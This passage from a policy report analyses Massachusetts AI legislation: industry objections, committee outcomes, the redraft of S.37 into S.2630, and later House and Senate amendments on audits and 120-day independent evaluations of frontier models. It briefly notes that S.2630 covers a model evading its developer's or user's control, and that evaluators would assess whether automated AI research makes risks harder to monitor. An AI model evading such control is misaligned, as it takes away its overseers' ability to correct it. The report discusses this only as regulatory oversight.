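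The association first objected to the scope of many AI proposals, which cover decisions on "a financial or lending service." It thought this phrase would catch harmless uses of AI and preferred "lending or credit services." The broader phrase is in H.97 and, in almost the same form, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.94*, though the association's statement lists only H.94. Both bills put their main duties on AI that weighs heavily in important decisions, so a bank's tool for answering questions about opening hours would not be subject to those duties under either wording. The wording would matter for decisions such as whether to open or close someone's account. The banks' version would probably exclude these, though they are not obviously low-risk for the customer.

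The association also argued that consumers could already appeal credit decisions under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Those laws require lenders to give reasons for a refusal and let people dispute errors in their credit reports. H.94 would add a process to appeal or correct the decision itself.

The association's request to exempt anti-fraud technology was better supported. It warned that if a bank must tell people when it is using AI, criminals could change their behavior to avoid detection. H.94 has no exemption for anti-fraud tools. It would also require an explanation of how the system influenced an important decision, which could teach a fraudster what to change next time. The text of H.97 already exempts anti-fraud software, unless the software uses facial recognition, makes an important decision, or is a substantial factor in one. A tool that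 flagged a suspicious payment would normally be exempt, while one that led a bank to reject a mortgage application as fraudulent would not. This limit seems reasonable, because an honest applicant wrongly marked as a fraud needs an explanation most.

In its last and much broader request, the association asked to exempt every financial institution covered by the privacy title of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on how such institutions handle customers' personal information. The exemption would have covered the whole institution, not only the data that the federal law protects. Because the association wanted it in "any AI bills," including the FAIR Act, the exemption would have freed banks from the proposed limits on monitoring employees, even though the federal law does not protect employees from monitoring such as keystroke tracking.

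The Business Software Alliance was friendlier to regulation. It liked H.97's focus on high-risk uses and supported requiring companies to run risk management programs and assess the impact of their systems. It used most of its letter on the bill to propose narrower definitions. H.97 covers decisions that affect whether a consumer gets something and its "cost or terms." The alliance wanted to limit this to decisions about eligibility. A system that turned down a loan application would still be covered, but one that only set the interest rate on an approved loan probably would not. The alliance's proposed list also dropped legal services and essential government services. It added access to physical places open to the public, which might have covered a shop that barred a customer because of a false face match like the one Moore described.

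The alliance also proposed a change that would have protected companies that make general-purpose AI. Under H.97, a system becomes high-risk when somebody uses it for an important decision, even if its maker didn't intend that use. The alliance wanted "developer" to mean a company that designs a system specifically for high-risk use or substantially changes one. The problem is real, since the maker of a writing assistant may not know that a customer is ranking job applicants with it. H.97 already partly solves it by limiting the developer's duty of care to "intended and contracted uses."

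The alliance also wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer and to have no power to write rules. One of its arguments for a single enforcer was that the office could then give companies clear guidance, but rules are the clearest guidance a regulator can give. Under H.97, a company that followed the bill and the attorney general's rules would, in certain cases, start with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The bill's odd wording limits this presumption to cases brought within six months of the law taking effect. Companies also have six months to comply, so, read literally, the presumption would expire just as they needed it. The alliance's letter does not mention this problem, although it refers to unspecified feedback on other provisions.

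### Objections to S.37

In its separate letter on S.37, the Business Software Alliance (2025) objected to the bill's basic approach of regulating models above a certain size. It thought the law should regulate uses instead, because the same model might help run critical infrastructure or suggest a recipe. It asked the committee to refocus the bill on decisions about housing, jobs, credit and the like.

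That amendment would have made S.37 much like H.97 and dropped the bill's original subject. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous because of its capabilities, and the person misusing it is unlikely to be a deployer with a risk management program.

The alliance made a stronger case when it objected that S.37 held developers responsible for modified versions of their models and for later uses that they could not see or prevent. It pointed out that a model's potential for critical harm depends largely on how other companies use it and what safeguards they add. This is a serious problem for models that anyone can download and alter. The alliance's complaint about "full shutdown capabilities" was weaker, since the requirement covered only copies and versions under the developer's control.

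The letter praised S.37 for leaving enforcement exclusively to the attorney general, but the bill would also have let whistleblowers sue.

### Cato and NetChoice

Mittelsteadt worried about many states writing their own AI rules, but did not discuss any particular bill. He argued that states would define AI and measure its safety differently, so more disclosure could leave consumers knowing less. He imagined someone in Fall River, a city on the Rhode Island border, seeing a service labeled "AI" on one block and "not AI" a few streets away.

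The September agenda supports his argument, perhaps more than he realized. H.94 defines AI as any machine-based system that processes inputs to generate outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments." H.97 covers only systems that infer how to generate their outputs, which excludes much ordinary software. A simple program with fixed rules could therefore count as AI under H.94 but not under H.97.

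His second argument was that burdensome rules could keep people from getting life-saving AI. He cited the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a medical payments processor, which he said cost 12 surveyed Massachusetts hospitals about $24 million a day. He also cited figures from the driverless car company Waymo showing 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and said a study by the insurer Swiss Re supported them. These figures describe past events, but his claim that state laws would block such benefits is a prediction, and the bills before the committee give it little support. None of the 14 was about driverless cars. H.97 generally exempts cybersecurity tools, and S.35 excludes firewalls and antivirus software from its definition of an automated decision tool.

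NetChoice opposed S.51, a bill on social media algorithms, mainly on constitutional grounds. Bos argued that the bill's monthly audits would make platforms submit editorial decisions to the government, and that terms such as "addiction-like behaviors" were too vague to follow. Citing *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), she wrote that the Supreme Court had made clear that editorial algorithms are protected speech. The Court did treat some content moderation as protected in that case, but it expressly left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Supporters of bills like S.51 worry most about those feeds.

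She objected on practical grounds that S.51 would undermine privacy. Platforms would have to report how many children used them in each of five age bands, the youngest from birth to five, and so would need to collect more data about everyone's age. Bos suggested teaching online safety in schools, funding child abuse investigations and updating the law on abuse images to cover those made with AI. S.48, on the same agenda, proposed that last change, but she did not mention the bill in her statement.

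### Missing voices

Two AI-written summaries of public meetings from the company Citizen Portal name more witnesses. They are useful leads but contain errors. One, *Massachusetts hearing spotlights FAIR Act to curb workplace AI surveillance* (2025), misspells Kaszynski's name as "Kasinski" and lists a "Matt Cherrer" of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. This is almost certainly Matthew Scherer, who works on workers' rights there. He, Lynch and Amanda Ballantyne wrote an article supporting the FAIR Act, CommonWealth Beacon's *We need to protect workers from dangerous bossware technology*.

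According to the summary, this witness cited research on support for transparency, and the article describes a study that matches that description. In the study, between 94% and 96% of liberal, moderate and conservative workers wanted employers to disclose what data they collected. The workers had discussed workplace surveillance with each other before answering, so the figures may be higher than an ordinary poll would find.

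Citizen Portal's *Experts and industry groups debate Massachusetts proposals for model audits* (2025) lists the Massachusetts Insurance Federation, the Massachusetts High Technology Council, an engineer named Malik Patel and a lawyer named John Weaver. McLane Middleton's *John Weaver to Present on AI Webinar for TerraLex* describes a lawyer of that name as chair of a law firm's AI practice, but does not confirm that he testified. The Citizen Portal summary attributes to the insurance federation a warning that H.94 and H.97 could cover predictive models that insurers have used for decades. This is a good point about H.94, whose definition of AI would fit almost any pricing formula that runs on a computer.

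The records found for this report contain no testimony from an academic, an AI safety group or an individual AI developer. Some may still have testified, because the records include only what a few organizations and reporters chose to publish. The software alliance lists OpenAI and Microsoft as members, but its letter does not show what each member thinks. The gap matters most for S.37, because no confirmed witness except Finegold supported the bill's rules on catastrophic harm, and no independent expert addressed how likely such harm was.

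For the two earlier hearings, no testimony was found on S.49, the cybersecurity training bill heard on April 9, or S.32, the digital impersonation study heard on July 10. The July statement by CCIA (2025), a trade association of computer and communications companies, concerned a bill on social media feeds instead.

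## Which bills were reported out, and what followed

The committee reported out, in some form, eight of the 14 bills it heard on September 11, 2025, and put two into a study order. On October 16, the committee's senators reported S.35 under its own number and replaced four other Senate bills with new drafts. Its representatives reported their bills on December 24.

| Bill | Subject | Committee's decision | Last confirmed position |
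|---|---|---|---|
| S.35 | FAIR Act | Favorable, October 16, 2025 | Reported by the committee |
| H.77 | FAIR Act | Favorable, December 24, 2025 | House Ways and Means, June 2026 |
| S.37 | Frontier models | New draft S.2630, October 16, 2025 | Senate Ways and Means, March 2026 |
| S.44 | Election misinformation | New draft S.2631, October 16, 2025 | Reported by the committee |
| H.76 | Election misinformation | Unconfirmed | Off the committee's list by February 2026 |
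| S.46 | AI in health care decisions | New draft S.2632, October 16, 2025 | Reported by the committee |
| S.48 | AI-generated child sexual abuse material | New draft S.2633, October 16, 2025 | Reported by the committee |
| S.51 | Social media algorithms | Unconfirmed | Off the committee's list by February 2026 |
| H.74 | Digital replica contracts | Unconfirmed | Off the committee's list by February 2026 |
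| H.81 | Disclosure of AI use | Study order H.5073, February 12, 2026 | In study |
| H.83 | Electricity demand commission | Unconfirmed | Off the committee's list by February 2026 |
| H.90 | Provenance | Study order H.5073, February 12, 2026 | In study |
| H.94 | High-risk AI systems | Attached to H.97, December 24, 2025 | Continues only through H.97 |
| H.97 | High-risk AI systems | Favorable, December 24, 2025 | House Ways and Means, August 2026 |

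The FAIR Act is the only proposal that both the senators and the representatives are known to have supported. Even so, the House version, H.77, was still with House Ways and Means eight months after the Senate version left the committee.

H.97 advanced in its original wording. *MA H97* (2025), a page on the commercial bill tracker LegiScan, lists the introduced text as the latest version and marks the bill as replacing H.94. The committee therefore did not adopt the narrower definitions the software companies had requested. It also did not add H.94's broad rule on AI in advertising to H.97, so that rule did not advance.

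The study order for H.81 and H.90 drew one dissent. The study's report is due by December 31, 2026, five days before the session ends, so legislators will have almost no time to turn any findings into law. The July bill on digital impersonation, S.32, had already gone into a separate study order in October 2025.

The outcomes of H.74, H.76, H.83 and S.51 are less certain. By February 11, 2026, all four were no longer on the committee's list of pending bills, but the list does not show where they went. Their absence does not imply a favorable report, since H.81 and H.90 had also left the list. S.51 was not among the five bills that the senators reported in October. It is also unclear whether the House voted on election deepfakes, the subject of H.76.

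### How S.2630 changed S.37

S.2630 kept S.37's title, its trust fund for AI companies and its threshold of 10^26 computing operations, but replaced most of the safety rules. The senators filed the redraft on October 8, 2025, and modeled it closely on SB 53, a California law on frontier models that Governor Newsom had signed nine days earlier.

| Subject | S.37 | S.2630 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
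| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Safety plan | Every covered developer, before training | Only developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk remained | Allowed once the developer publishes a transparency report |
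| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside review | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Computing clusters | Customer checks and shutdown ability | No rules |
| Largest fine | 5% of the cost of the training computation, then 15% | $1 million per violation |

The most important change was to let companies set their own safety standard. Under S.2630, a "large frontier developer" would have to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework would have to explain how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, reduces the risks, protects its model weights, and manages models it uses only internally. The company could still release a dangerous model if its framework allowed it and the company was honest about the risks.

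Under the Massachusetts Legislature's text, every developer of a frontier model, large or small, would have to publish a transparency report when releasing one. A smaller developer's report would need to include only a website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Smaller developers would not have to disclose anything about safety testing. Large developers would also have to summarize their risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They would send the attorney general a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

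The redraft also made the incident-reporting rules much weaker. S.37 would have required developers to report a theft of model weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while S.2630 would require a report only if the theft had already led to death or bodily injury.

The treatment of cyberattacks also changed. S.37 covered a model that gave a person precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. S.2630 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight," so a human hacker who used a model as an assistant would generally fall outside the definition. But S.2630 also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, which S.37 did not list as a separate danger.

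Whistleblower protection also became narrower. S.37 covered employees generally, while S.2630 protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a serious danger while working on something else might have no protection. S.2630 also lets employees use "the hotline described in this section," but the section does not describe one.

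S.2630's fines are smaller than S.37's largest fines but easier to impose, because they do not depend on harm or an imminent threat. A large developer could be fined for failing to publish a required document or for breaking its own framework.

S.2630 dropped the shutdown requirement and the responsibility for modified models, both of which the Business Software Alliance had criticized. But it kept the regulation of models by size, which the alliance disliked most.

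The redraft also added MassCompute, a public cloud computing cluster to be housed at public universities if possible. If lawmakers provided the money, a 14-member consortium would plan the cluster and report to the Legislature on its costs and management. Senator Moore's press release instead describes MassCompute as a board that would make rules, possibly because of a misreading of a clause that gives the attorney general the power to issue regulations "in consultation with MassCompute."

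### A case that the two bills treat differently

Suppose a company with no affiliates and $300 million in yearly revenue spends $150 million to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations.

All of S.37's safety duties would have applied to this company, because the model is above both the computing and the cost thresholds. Those duties included a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The maximum fine would have been $7.5 million for a first violation and $22.5 million for later ones.

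Under S.2630, the company would count as a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report critical incidents within 15 days, publish the basic transparency report, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and follow the whistleblower rules. It would not need a safety framework or need to publish risk assessments.

Even these duties would be hard to enforce, because the penalty clause applies only to "a large frontier developer." Under S.2630, the company would face no fine for failing to report a fatal incident. Employees could still sue over retaliation, and other state laws might apply to false statements. The attorney general could also write regulations to enforce the chapter, but might not be able to add a fine that the Legislature left out. This looks like a drafting gap, since there is little reason to require incident reports from smaller developers and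 then penalize only large ones.

S.2630 covers some models that S.37 would not have covered. At the price in this example, 10^26 operations cost $75 million. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost $90 million, which is below S.37's cost threshold, but it would use enough computation for S.2630 to cover it. This difference would matter more as computing gets cheaper.

### The House amendment

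S.2630 went to Senate Ways and Means on the day the committee reported it. The Legislature's bill history showed no further action as of March 2026, but that summer lawmakers put very similar rules into a much larger economic development bill.

Ryan reported that Governor Maura Healey's original economic development proposal did not include the AI safety rules. In the House, Representative Mark Cusack of Braintree tried to add some through *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which copied much of S.2630, including MassCompute. Representative Francisco Paulino, the sponsor of H.94, co-sponsored the amendment.

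Cusack's amendment was stricter than S.2630. It made theft of model weights a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. It also required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check their compliance and, at least every 180 days, to publish a report on catastrophic risks and have independent evaluators assess their models. Evaluators could not take a job with the developer for a year after their report came out.

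The amendment also changed the definition of a large developer to a company that has more than $500 million in revenue from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a well-funded company that had little revenue but was building very powerful models. The company in the example above would still count as small unless it spent that much.

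Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), opposed the amendment on July 7, 2026. CCIA and SIIA (2026) argued that there were no recognized standards, licenses or oversight for companies that audit AI developers. They wanted Massachusetts to study the idea first, as they said Virginia and Connecticut were doing.

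This objection had some merit. Cusack's amendment gave the attorney general a year to publish standards for independent evaluators, but evaluations could begin on July 1, 2027. If the law took effect in late summer 2026, the first evaluations might come before the standards. The groups' warning about small businesses and startups was much weaker because the audits applied only to developers above the revenue or spending threshold.

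The amendment's rules were not in the bill that the House passed, which had no rules for frontier models, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It is less clear why they were left out. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* shows that the House grouped many proposals into large "consolidated" amendments, and leaders can omit a proposal when they write the combined text. Cusack may also have withdrawn the amendment, or members may have rejected it.

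The House passed its bill on July 8 by 148 votes to 2. Representatives were voting on the whole package, so the result doesn't show that they opposed AI safety rules. The bill did include grants for developing and applying AI in fields such as health care and advanced manufacturing.

### The Senate's 120-day evaluations

The Senate went further than the House. On July 16, its Ways and Means Committee released a replacement for the House bill (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026) with a chapter on frontier models that shared many terms and much of its structure with S.2630. Senator Mike Rush then offered an amendment to add outside checks (Massachusetts Legislature, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026).

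Rush's amendment calls for a yearly audit and a separate evaluation at least every 120 days. In the audit, an outside company would check whether a large developer had followed the law's requirements, including its own safety framework. In the evaluation, independent experts would examine the developer's models and judge how likely the models were to cause each type of catastrophe. A developer could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework and still get a critical evaluation.

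Evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents. They could question the developer, which would have to give reasonable answers. They would assess how well the models could automate AI research and whether that ability made the risks greater or harder to monitor. Within 30 days of giving the developer their report, they would have to publish a version of it and say whether they disagreed with the developer's conclusions.

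Developers would have to update their own risk reports at least every 180 days and engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each one. A company that published two reports a year would need about four evaluations, one after each report and another before the next, to stay within the 120-day limit.

The evaluators would have no power to block a release, and Ryan reported that the state could not use their findings to halt AI development. The Senate restored outside review, which the committee had removed from S.37, but did not restore S.37's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

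The Senate passed the package, including the 120-day requirement, just after midnight on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). This explains why the Senate's press release, reproduced in Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), gives the date as July 23.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the Senate's proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." But OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, preferred a standard like Illinois's, under which an outside auditor checks once a year whether developers are following their own safety guidelines and making the required disclosures.

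Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He told Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison is fair about the amount of work involved, but it also shows why someone might want the evaluations, since checking the brake lights doesn't establish that the engine is safe.

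OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers that worried lawmakers. Rush's amendment only partly supports this argument, because it sets a regular schedule for evaluations but does not make a developer wait for one before releasing a model. Frequent reviews could still slow releases by taking up the time of the staff who test new models.

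OpenAI's complaint about inconsistent state laws is stronger. A company that operates nationally might need a yearly audit for Illinois and evaluations every few months for Massachusetts. But only the Massachusetts evaluations would provide an independent judgment of how dangerous the models are, and Massachusetts would lose that by adopting the Illinois standard.

### Waiting for a compromise

On July 30, 2026, the House refused to accept the Senate's version, and the two chambers appointed a conference committee to negotiate. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026) names Representatives Michlewitz, Fiola and Soter and Senators Finegold, Rodrigues and Durant as the conferees. Finegold, who wrote S.37, will therefore help decide whether its successor survives. Michlewitz, who chairs House Ways and Means, received the trade groups'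 letter against Cusack's amendment. His committee also has H.77 and H.97.

In earlier sessions, July 31 was effectively the deadline for major bills. Healy (2026) reported in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that the new rules let lawmakers hold formal sessions after that date to vote on conference bills. This gave the negotiators five more months, but they had not agreed by early December.

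House Majority Leader Michael Moran said in November that he did not expect the Legislature to finish all 13 bills then outstanding (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the week of November 23 (Katzen, 2026, *Beacon Hill Roll Call*). On December 3, the economic development bill was still in negotiations. Michlewitz said lawmakers might not finish all 12 remaining conference bills, but his Senate counterpart, Senator Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic, according to Mendelsohn.

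The negotiators may also need to change some dates. Rush's amendment would start the audits and evaluations on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. It is unclear whether companies that are already large would get the 180 days. The attorney general would have a year to plan how to set standards for evaluators and support new ones, so the problem the trade groups raised in the House remains.

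The AI rules will become law only if negotiators keep them in the final bill, both chambers pass it and Healey approves it. The session ends on January 5, 2027. Like any other bill, the FAIR Act, H.97 and the committee's four new drafts will expire if they have not reached the governor by then, and their supporters would have to start again in the next session.
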